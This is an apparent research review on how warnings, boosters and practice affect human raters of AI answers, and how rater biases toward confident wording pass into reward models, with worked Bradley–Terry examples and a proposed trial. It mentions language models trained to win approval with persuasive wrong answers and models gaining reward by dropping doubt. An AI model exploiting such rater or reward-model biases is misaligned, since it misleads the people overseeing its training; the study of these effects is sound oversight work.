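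The meta-analysis gives weaker support. The average effect was 0.34 with a warning before the first reading and 0.44 without one, but the difference was not significant after Ye and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies. The average was 0.38 with a warning before the later ratings and 0.37 without one. The meta-analysis compares separate studies that differed in many ways, whereas Jalbert's team varied the warning within their own experiments, so their result is better evidence that an early warning can work. The meta-analysis suggests that the usual benefit is small.

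Asking people to judge truth at the first reading made a larger difference. The effect was 0.10 in studies that did this, compared with 0.42 when people performed an unrelated task and 0.47 when they simply read or listened. This protection seems to last only about two days. Labelling the source may do less. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, people first read statements labelled as advertising, as scientific studies or not at all. The labels did not significantly affect how true the statements seemed later.

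Nadarevic and Aßfalg (2017) warned people about the illusory truth effect and asked them to avoid it. Their first warning did not significantly reduce the effect. In a second experiment, they added reminders and questions to check that people had understood the warning, and the effect became smaller but did not disappear. A developer could adapt the comprehension check by asking raters to explain a warning in their own words before they start.

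The experiments on timing suggest that raters should see a warning before the answer rather than beside the scoring buttons. But unlike the participants in these experiments, raters usually judge an answer as they first read it. If they are already thinking about whether it is true, a warning may add little. If the developer asks raters only which of two answers is better, they may read more passively, and a question such as "Is any claim in this answer false?" would probably help more than a general warning.

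Raters do encounter repeated claims. Two answers to the same question may contain the same mistake, and one rater may see a model repeat a false claim in many answers over several weeks. Raters could be warned that a claim may seem familiar only because they have read it in earlier answers, and asked to look for independent support.

Most persuasive wrong answers, however, are fluent because they are well written, even when the rater has never seen the claim. The experiments on repetition did not test warnings about good writing, and they mostly used single statements, whereas an AI answer may surround a false claim with true ones and a plausible argument.

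## How long the effects last

Most of the experiments described so far tested people within minutes or days of a warning or lesson, but raters may grade answers for weeks. Psychologists have followed some inoculated people for months. The effects often shrink within days, and practice or a reminder of the lesson slows this decline more than another warning does.

### Text, game and video over a month

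Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, report five experiments with 11,759 Americans in total. They tested a text, the Bad News game and a video, and measured the effects at intervals of up to about 30 days. Some participants received a booster after about ten days.

The text experiment had 1,825 participants. Some read a message about the scientific consensus on human-caused global warming and the misinformation that disputes it. Just before the test, everyone saw a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree, and then estimated what percentage of climate scientists accept that humans are causing climate change (the correct answer is 97%). The petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80% among people who had not read the message, but the estimate rose from 85%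 to 92% among those who had just read it.

In the game experiment, 674 people rated how reliable misleading posts were. The three video experiments, with 2,219, 4,821 and 2,220 participants, used a lesson on emotionally manipulative language. Participants then rated how manipulative ten social media posts were. For each story, they saw either a neutral or a manipulative version, chosen at random.

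The table gives the difference between treated and untreated people, in standard deviations. The video results come from the last experiment, in which everyone also took a test right after the first video.

| Treatment | Outcome | At once | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Estimated agreement among scientists | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
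| Game | Ratings of misleading posts | 0.78 | 0.24 (could be chance) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | Gap between ratings of manipulative and neutral posts | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

Only the video experiments came close to measuring discrimination, because they compared ratings of two versions of a story, and general suspicion would raise both. Even there, more extreme ratings could widen the gap, and people who notice emotional language may still miss a false claim. The game experiment counted only ratings of misleading posts, so general suspicion could explain its result. The text experiment measured a single belief that the message had addressed, so people may just have remembered the message.

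The text lost about half its effect in the first eight days, but only about a quarter of the remainder over the next three weeks. The effect after 29 days was 0.28; it would have been about 0.07 if it had kept shrinking at the early rate. The 29-day estimate is imprecise (95 percent interval 0.09 to 0.47), but the pattern suggests that a first booster should come early. The pattern does not support McGuire's idea that resistance may need time to develop.

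The game's effect was no longer statistically significant after nine days. However, many people had dropped out and the interval still includes an effect of up to 0.50, so the effect may have persisted.

### What the boosters did

People who read the climate message again after about eight days showed a larger effect at the end of the month than those who had read it once, but the difference was not significant. The booster for the game Bad News was a five-minute version in which players chose three techniques to revise and used them in a new scenario. It improved their memory of the original game but had no clear effect on their ratings.

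The last video experiment compared several boosters. Nine days after the first video, each inoculated participant watched one of four others.

| Second video | Content | Effect after 29 days |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No further inoculation | 0.23 |
| Threat booster | Emotional music and a warning about manipulative content, without explaining the methods | 0.26 |
| Repetition | The original lesson and warning again | 0.25 |
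| Memory booster | The explanation of the methods, without the warning or the emotional music | 0.44 |

Only the memory booster made a clear difference. Its advantage over the control video was about three times the standard error, calculated here from the published results. The threat booster, the closest of the four to a bare warning, added almost nothing. A developer would probably gain little by regularly reminding raters that answers may be wrong without also reminding them what to look for.

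About 60 percent of the participants in this experiment dropped out before the final test. Those who completed all three sessions may have been unusually conscientious, so the effects could fade faster in other people.

### Forgetting or losing interest

Inoculated people might become easier to mislead again because they forget what they learned or because they no longer care about resisting. Maertens and colleagues propose a model that includes both but gives memory the larger role:

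1. The treatment makes people feel that someone could mislead them, which motivates them to resist.
2. Motivated people pay more attention to the lesson and remember more of it.
3. When they later see a misleading message, they have to recall the lesson in order to apply it.
4. Their memory fades, quickly at first and then more slowly, and their resistance fades with it.
5. A booster that refreshes the memory restores some of the resistance.

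To test the model, the researchers gave participants a 12-question quiz about the treatment and asked how motivated they felt to resist misinformation. After 29 days, people in the text experiment who had received the booster remembered much more than those who had read the message once. Motivation did not differ significantly among these two groups and the untreated group, so it is unlikely to explain why the treated groups still gave higher estimates. In the game experiment, people who remembered more rated misleading posts as less reliable, and motivation seemed to matter only because motivated people remembered more.

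Much of this evidence is correlational, so people who remember a lesson well may just be more attentive and would judge posts well without it. The boosters are a better test because the researchers assigned them at random, but their results do not fit the model neatly. Rewatching the original video improved quiz scores by 0.33 standard deviations and the memory booster improved them by 0.27, yet only the memory booster clearly improved people's ratings. The Bad News booster also improved memory without a clear benefit.

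The quiz may be part of the problem, because it asked what the treatment had contained, such as which example the video had used. Someone who watches the same video twice will remember the example better but may be no better at recognising the technique in a new post. On present evidence, forgetting explains the decline better than lost motivation does, but remembering a lesson's content is not enough to keep its effect. If a developer quizzes raters on the guidelines, good scores won't show that the raters can still spot a wrong answer.

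### How a test can prolong the effect it measures

*Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test* (Capewell, Maertens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with 503 and 673 participants. The first varied whether people took a test, rating social media posts, right after an inoculation video. All participants rated posts 48 hours later. Those who had taken the early test still distinguished untrustworthy posts from neutral ones better than untreated people did, by 0.42 standard deviations. Those who had not taken it were no better than untreated people (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations). The second experiment used a game and had very similar results.

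Rating posts after a lesson makes the lesson easier to recall later, because people have to practise recalling it and applying it to new examples. In the game experiment, Capewell and colleagues found evidence that the early test worked by strengthening memory. Showing people unrelated videos alongside the inoculation did not weaken the inoculation's effect, so lack of practice seems to have been a bigger problem than distraction.

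An earlier paper by Maertens's team, *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (2021), shows that repeated testing can change how long the effect appears to last. In its first experiment, people who had played Bad News were tested regularly, and the effect on their ratings of fake news remained stable for at least three months. In another experiment, without the regular tests, the effect was no longer significant after two months. In a third, the researchers found that people were not just remembering their earlier answers to the same headlines.

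The Southampton group reanalysed the first experiment and found that players had only become more distrustful in general, not better at discriminating. The effect that lasted for three months was therefore probably distrust, which means that regular testing can preserve distrust as well as skill.

Testing may also explain an apparent contradiction in the 2025 paper, which describes video effects as lasting up to a month but also as losing significance within two weeks without a booster. The month-long effect comes from the last video experiment, in which everyone took a test immediately after the first video. An earlier experiment tested separate groups at each interval, so nobody had practised on a previous test. Maertens and colleagues compare the two experiments and count the immediate test as a kind of booster.

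Capewell and colleagues argue that lasting effects require active practice. This seems too strong for lessons about a single fact, since the climate message still had an effect after 29 days among people who had not been tested since reading it. The claim is more plausible for lessons about a general technique, which people have to recognise in unfamiliar material. Most prebunking for raters would teach general techniques.

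Raters start grading soon after reading their instructions, so their ordinary work might provide the practice if the answers include what they were taught to look for. The posts in these experiments were chosen to include what participants had just learned about. A rater who learns to compare citations with claims and then grades a hundred answers without citations gets no practice. A developer could avoid this by putting a few suitable answers at the start of the first session.

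### Election rumours before and after the vote

Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, tested whether the effects of prebunking would last through a real event that kept its subject in the news. They recruited 5,432 registered American voters in the two weeks before the November 2024 presidential election and followed up with 4,385 of them from 11 to 15 November.

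OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the prebunking material, which dealt with rumours about either non-citizens voting or errors in voter rolls. About a ninth of participants were assigned to read articles and the rest to discuss the same content with a chatbot. Untreated participants received AI-written material on other voting topics in the same formats. Everyone then read two real articles that spread rumours on their assigned topic and rated their agreement with the rumour from 0 to 10.

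| Effect of prebunking, in points on a 0–10 scale | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in rumours on the assigned topic | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Belief in rumours on the other topic | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | +0.16 | +0.08 (could be chance) |

About three-fifths of the effect on the assigned rumours remained. The effect on rumours the material had not addressed was at least as large and shrank less, which suggests people had learned something broader than answers to particular claims. They may also have become more doubtful of any claim about election fraud. All the rumours were false, so the experiment can't show whether prebunking would have made people reject a true report of an election problem.

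The early rise in confidence in the vote count is some evidence that the prebunking did not make people distrust everything. The rise later disappeared, but this is hard to interpret because Republicans became more confident in the count once their candidate had won, and that change was several times larger than the effect of the prebunking.

The articles seemed to work at least as well as the chatbot. In a model that adjusts for people's initial beliefs, the articles lowered belief in the assigned rumours by 0.61 points before the election and 0.31 after it, while the chatbot lowered it by 0.30 and 0.18. Neither difference between the formats was significant, and only 624 people had been assigned to the articles. The chatbot may have had less effect partly because 31 percent of those assigned to it sent fewer than three messages. A developer using interactive material would need to check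 that raters complete it.

Everyone in this experiment also answered questions about the rumours right after the treatment. If early tests help people remember a lesson, those questions may have made the effect after the election larger. Linegar and colleagues did not include a group that answered the questions only at the follow-up.

### Raters who work for weeks

A warning that stays on the screen can lose its effect through habituation, the tendency to respond less to something that keeps reappearing without consequences. Forgetting is not a problem, because the rater can reread the warning at any time. Many computer users dismiss familiar security messages without reading them, and raters could start to ignore a warning beside every answer in the same way. The medical students who ignored ChatGPT's disclaimer may already have seen it many times.

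The experiments on AI advice were too short to show how quickly raters would get used to a warning. In Nahar's study, people saw the warning beside only 18 answers. The students who classified tissue samples read about the AI's error rate once, and the benefit was significant only in the second half of the trials, so it showed no sign of wearing off within a session. It could still fade over weeks of grading. Changing the wording or showing the warning only beside certain kinds of answer might slow this, but a selective warning may also make raters think the developer has found an error.

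Raters may also miss more wrong answers simply because wrong answers have become rare. The same thing happens when people search luggage scans for weapons: the rarer the weapons, the larger the share they miss. Signal detection theory shows why a sensible person might do this. To make as many correct decisions as possible, a rater should set the threshold at

c = ln(share of wrong answers / share of right answers) / d′

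where ln is the natural logarithm. The first section's unwarned raters had a d′ of 0.91. If half the answers are wrong, the best threshold is 0, and such a rater approves 68 percent of right answers and 32 percent of wrong ones. If only a tenth are wrong, the best threshold is −2.41, and the same rater approves almost all the right answers but also about 97 percent of the wrong ones. The rater's discrimination hasn't changed. With so few errors to find, rejecting an answer on a weak suspicion is usually a mistake.

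A general warning will probably wear off with this experience, because a rater who reads that answers may be wrong and then sees one correct answer after another learns that suspicion is seldom justified. Real raters are unlikely to follow the formula exactly, and they often don't find out which answers were wrong. But they may still form an impression of how reliable a model is, and Peters's participants did react when the AI began to make more errors.

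A developer could counteract this through pay. If a rater lost nine times as much pay for accepting a wrong answer as for rejecting a right one, the best threshold in the second case would return to 0. The rater would then reject about a third of the right answers, so the developer would have to decide how many right answers it was worth losing to catch a wrong one. Fewer would be lost if raters were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

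Another possibility is to mix practice answers, already known to be right or wrong, into raters' normal work and tell them afterwards how they did. The practice would remind them of the lesson, and the corrections would show them when they had been too trusting or too suspicious. The results of the memory booster and the early tests support using practice as a reminder. The best evidence for corrections comes from Leder and colleagues, who found that corrections still improved ratings of both true and false headlines a week later. Judging truth while reading can also protect people from the effect of repetition, but apparently for only about two days.

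The practice answers should include some correct answers that look suspicious, so that raters don't learn to reject everything. They should also include new examples, because watching the same lesson again did little in the video experiment and a model's errors change as training continues. The early decline in the text experiment suggests starting practice within the first week, but none of these studies compared schedules.

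None of the experiments described so far followed warned raters through weeks of grading. Such a study would need separate groups that take their first test at different times, because an early test could prolong the effect. It would also need to vary how often wrong answers appear, because otherwise a change in the raters' threshold for judging an answer wrong could be mistaken for forgetting.

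## What a warned rater teaches a reward model

Most of the experiments described so far asked people to judge one item at a time. Raters more often compare two answers and choose the one they think is better, and a warning can affect those choices differently. A warning that makes raters more suspicious in general may not change which answer they choose, while one that makes them distrust confident wording can correct the training data or distort it in a new way.

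### A model of one choice

Developers usually describe such choices with the Bradley–Terry model, published by two statisticians in 1952. It gives every answer a score, and the chance that a rater prefers answer 1 depends only on how far its score is ahead:

P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(score 1 − score 2), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Equal scores give a 50 percent chance, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent and a lead of 2.5 gives 92 percent. Reward models commonly use the same formula, as Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) explain in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. The developer adjusts the reward model until its score differences fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

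A score can also be a weighted sum of an answer's features, an idea that *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces back to 1973. Two features are enough to show what a warning might do:

P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(a · difference in correctness + b · difference in confidence)

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Confidence is 1 for confident wording and 0 for hedged wording, such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The weight a measures how strongly correctness influences the rater, so a higher value of a means better discrimination. The weight b measures how strongly confident wording influences the rater. All the numbers in the next table are invented.

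| Raters | a | b | Confident wrong answer beats hedged right one | Confident right answer beats hedged wrong one | Right answer beats equally confident wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 1 | 1.5 | 62% | 92% | 73% |
| Warning reduces the weight of confidence | 1 | 0.5 | 38% | 82% | 73% |
| Warning overshoots | 1 | −1.5 | 8% | 38% | 73% |
| Training improves discrimination | 2 | 1.5 | 38% | 97% | 88% |

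Without a warning, raters usually prefer a confident wrong answer to a hedged right one. A warning that cuts b to 0.5 reverses this preference, but makes raters slightly less accurate when the confident answer is right. If the warning overcorrects, raters treat confidence as a fault and choose a confident right answer over a hedged wrong one only 38 percent of the time. If both kinds of mixed pair are equally common, these raters choose the right answer 65 percent of the time, the same as unwarned raters.

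When both answers are equally confident, the difference in confidence is zero and b drops out of the formula. The right answer then wins 73 percent of the time however raters weigh confidence, and only a larger a can raise that rate.

The reward model learns these weights along with the other patterns in the raters' choices. If b is 1.5, the language model can raise its score by dropping every expression of doubt, and if b is −1.5, it can do so by adding "I'm not sure" to every answer, even the correct ones.

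### Suspicion of every answer

Many of the warnings in earlier experiments made people more suspicious of true and false items alike. When a rater compares two answers, this is like subtracting the same number from both scores, so the rater's choice stays the same. For a developer who collects only comparisons, a warning that just makes raters stricter is therefore less risky, but it doesn't improve the data either.

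Strictness does matter when raters grade answers one at a time. Suppose the unwarned raters in the table approve an answer with probability σ(score − 0.5). They approve 88 percent of confident right answers (score 2.5) and 73 percent of confident wrong ones (score 1.5). If a warning raises their standard from 0.5 to 1.5, these rates fall to 73 and 50 percent. A developer who trains further on only the approved answers would lose many right answers along with the wrong ones.

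The harm may be smaller if the developer trains a reward model on the grades, because a warning that lowers every score by the same amount does not change which answers score highest. But if warned raters grade a new model's answers and unwarned raters grade an old model's, the new model will look worse than it is. A developer who introduces a warning partway through a project should therefore not compare approval rates from before and after.

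### How much raters favour confidence

The b of 1.5 in the table is probably too high for ordinary comparisons. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how closely raters' choices in three collections of human preferences matched the answer that "makes more confident statements". Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.22 and 0.29. If either answer in a pair was equally likely to be the more confident one, raters chose the more confident answer about 61 to 65 percent of the time. That would correspond to a b of roughly 0.45 to 0.6 if the answers differed only in confidence, but they also differed in other ways, and the more confident answer may often have been more useful.

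If b starts at 0.5, a warning that lowers it by 1 takes it to −0.5, which makes one kind of mistake rarer and another more common. Hedged right answers then beat confident wrong ones 82 percent of the time, up from 62, but confident right answers beat hedged wrong ones 62 percent of the time, down from 82.

In 2023, Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and how highly people rated its quality, with cautiously worded answers rated lowest. They could not tell whether assertiveness raised the ratings or good answers simply seemed more assertive. But their crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers, which suggests that confident wording can lower the weight a as well as raise the weight b. The simple formula treats the two weights as independent, so it may understate the damage from confident wording.

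Wording seems to matter much less when people know the right answer. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), nine people judged answers with a reference answer to compare against. Their accuracy was 87.3 percent for both plain and confident wording, and 87.0 percent for hedged wording. Raters seldom have a reference answer, but this result suggests they rely on tone mainly when they can't check the content. Giving them a good source might therefore reduce b without any warning about confidence.

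### How reward models treat doubt

Reward models can penalise hedging much more heavily than raters do. *Relying on the Unreliable* tested a reward model on short replies to questions about capital cities. Plain openings such as "It's" averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. In the human comparisons used to train that reward model, people preferred hedged texts only 9 percent less often than plain ones. The two results are not directly comparable, because a hedge made up most of each short reply but only a small part of the longer texts people compared.

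Bharadwaj and colleagues compared people and reward models more closely on five other features: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They wrote pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature and showed them to both. On average, the features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's preferences and +0.36 with those of a reward model. They traced part of this mismatch to small imbalances in the training data, where, for example, people had chosen the answer with more jargon 54.4 percent of the time. If the same is true of confident wording, a warning that nearly removes raters' preference for it could still leave a strong preference in the reward model.

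More recent reward models still penalise doubt. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four of them and one older model by starting some answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". When the right answer began this way, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On school maths questions, one of the five, which led a public ranking of reward models at the time, preferred a hedged right answer to an unhedged wrong one only 26.5 percent of the time. On three other sets of questions, it did so between 43 and 67 percent of the time.

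Fein and colleagues then corrected the reward models directly. They compared a model's internal activity for hedged and plain versions of the same answers, found the direction in which the two differed, and removed that direction from the calculation. The leading model now preferred the hedged right answer 68 percent of the time on the maths questions. Average accuracy on a broad benchmark stayed at 70.1 percent, so the correction removed a penalty without making the reward models better at recognising good answers in general. It changed b but not a, as defined above. A developer worried only about how reward models treat hedges might find this cheaper and more predictable than warning raters.

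The same experiments include a real case of overshooting, though it concerns length. Developers had selected the training data for several newer reward models to stop them from favouring long answers. One of these models scored the right answer above a wrong one 81.2 percent of the time when the right answer was concise, but only 56.2 percent when it was wordy. The attempt to remove a bias towards long answers had apparently produced a bias against them.

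### The weight that confidence deserves

If confident answers are more often right, ignoring confidence discards useful information, just as it would to ignore how confident a witness is at a properly run lineup. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) compared the error rates of hedged and unhedged answers from five openly available models. They used 142 factual questions, each asked once in full and once with an essential detail missing. Answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0 percent of the time, and answers without one were wrong 40.2 percent of the time.

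Based on these figures, if a pair has one right and one wrong answer and only one of them is hedged, the unhedged answer would be right roughly 70 percent of the time. The next table applies this to raters with a = 1.

| Weight of confidence (b) | Right answer chosen in such pairs |
|---|---|
| −1.5 | 54% |
| 0 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 76% |
| 1 | 77% |
| 1.5 | 76% |

The best b here is close to 1. Cutting it from 1.5 to 0.5 would make almost no difference overall, though it would help when the confident answer is wrong. A negative b would do serious harm. In practice, however, confidence could decide few comparisons, because about three-quarters of the wrong answers carried no hedge.

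The best weight also depends on how well a model's doubts match its mistakes. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) asked 210 people in five groups to judge whether an AI had picked the right puzzle piece. Only one group could see the AI's choice. People who saw only its usual messages accepted 78 percent of wrong choices and could not tell right choices from wrong ones. When the researchers added a precise description of the piece, and a hedge only where the choice was wrong, people accepted 36 percent of wrong choices and 74 percent of right ones. Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty, which predicted its errors poorly, made people defer to the doubt without judging any better. Raters who learn to defer to every hedge could make the same mistake.

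The best weight on confidence can also fall during training. As the language model learns that confident answers get higher reward, its confidence becomes a less reliable sign of correctness, and the weight that suited the original answers becomes too high.

Fein and colleagues propose a better order, in which a capable reward model scores confident right answers highest, followed by hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers and confident wrong answers. No value of b can produce that order, because a positive b puts the confident wrong answer above the hedged wrong one, and a negative b puts the hedged right answer above the confident right one. The formula needs a third weight, m, for answers that are both right and confident. With a = 1, b = −0.5 and m = 1, the four scores are 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.5, in the proposed order.

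*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* describes a way to train a reward model towards this pattern. The researchers added high and low confidence ratings to existing answers, then trained the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that people had chosen and low confidence on those they had rejected. On one set of maths problems, a language model trained with this method was 2.73 percentage points more accurate than one trained in the usual way, and the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 6.44 points smaller. But the method treats people's choices as a sign of quality, so when raters choose a persuasive wrong answer, the reward model learns to favour high confidence in that answer. Developers would still need raters who can recognise such errors.

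### A trial with raters and reward models

A trial could measure how a warning affects each weight. Researchers would need several hundred questions, each with a right answer and a persuasive wrong one, preferably from a model trained to win approval, like Wen's. Subject experts would read neutrally worded answers and label each as right or wrong, so that tone could not influence them. A language model would then write a confident and a hedged version of each answer, and the experts would check that both versions were still right or wrong as labelled.

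Each question would then have four answers, which form six possible pairs:

| Pair | What the choice measures |
|---|---|
| Confident right and confident wrong | Discrimination without help from tone |
| Hedged right and hedged wrong | The same, when both answers express doubt |
| Hedged right and confident wrong | Whether a warning corrects misplaced trust |
| Confident right and hedged wrong | Whether a warning overshoots |
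| Two versions of the same right answer | Preference for confidence when it is justified |
| Two versions of the same wrong answer | Preference for confidence when it is not |

The researchers would randomly assign raters to receive no warning, a general warning, a warning about confident wording, or practice with corrections. Each rater would see no more than one pair of answers to any question. Raters would also grade some answers individually, so the researchers could calculate d′ and response bias.

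Confidence gives no clue to whether an answer in this balanced set is correct, so any warning against trusting it will look more effective than it is. The trial should therefore include a second set of answers in the model's original wording. If a warning improves raters' judgement on the balanced set but worsens it on the original answers, it has probably made them ignore useful information.

Changes in b would be much easier to detect than changes in a. With about 60 independent judgements per group, a trial would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 62 to 38 percent in how often raters prefer confident wrong answers to hedged right ones. It would need about 1,200 per group to have the same chance of detecting a rise from 73 to 78 percent in how often they prefer right answers to equally confident wrong ones. A real trial would need more, because judgements by the same rater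 or about the same question are not independent. A small trial could easily show that a warning changed raters' taste in wording without showing whether it improved their judgement.

Raters should take the test again after a day, a week and a month of normal grading, but some in each group should take it for the first time only at the later dates.

Finally, the researchers would train a separate reward model on each group's comparisons, using the same starting model, questions and number of choices. They could use regression to estimate the weights for both the raters and the reward models. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) uses a similar method on votes from a French site where people compare chatbots, adding differences in presentation to a Bradley–Terry model. A warning would have failed in its main purpose if it lowered b among the raters but not in the reward model trained on their choices.

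The reward models should also be tested on new questions with kinds of error that the raters' training did not cover. An inexpensive last test would be to generate 64 answers to each question, take the one each reward model scores highest, and have experts check whether it is right without knowing which model selected it. Fein and colleagues used selection from 64 answers to test their correction for length. In this case, the test would show whether warning raters leads to more correct answers or only to answers that sound less sure.
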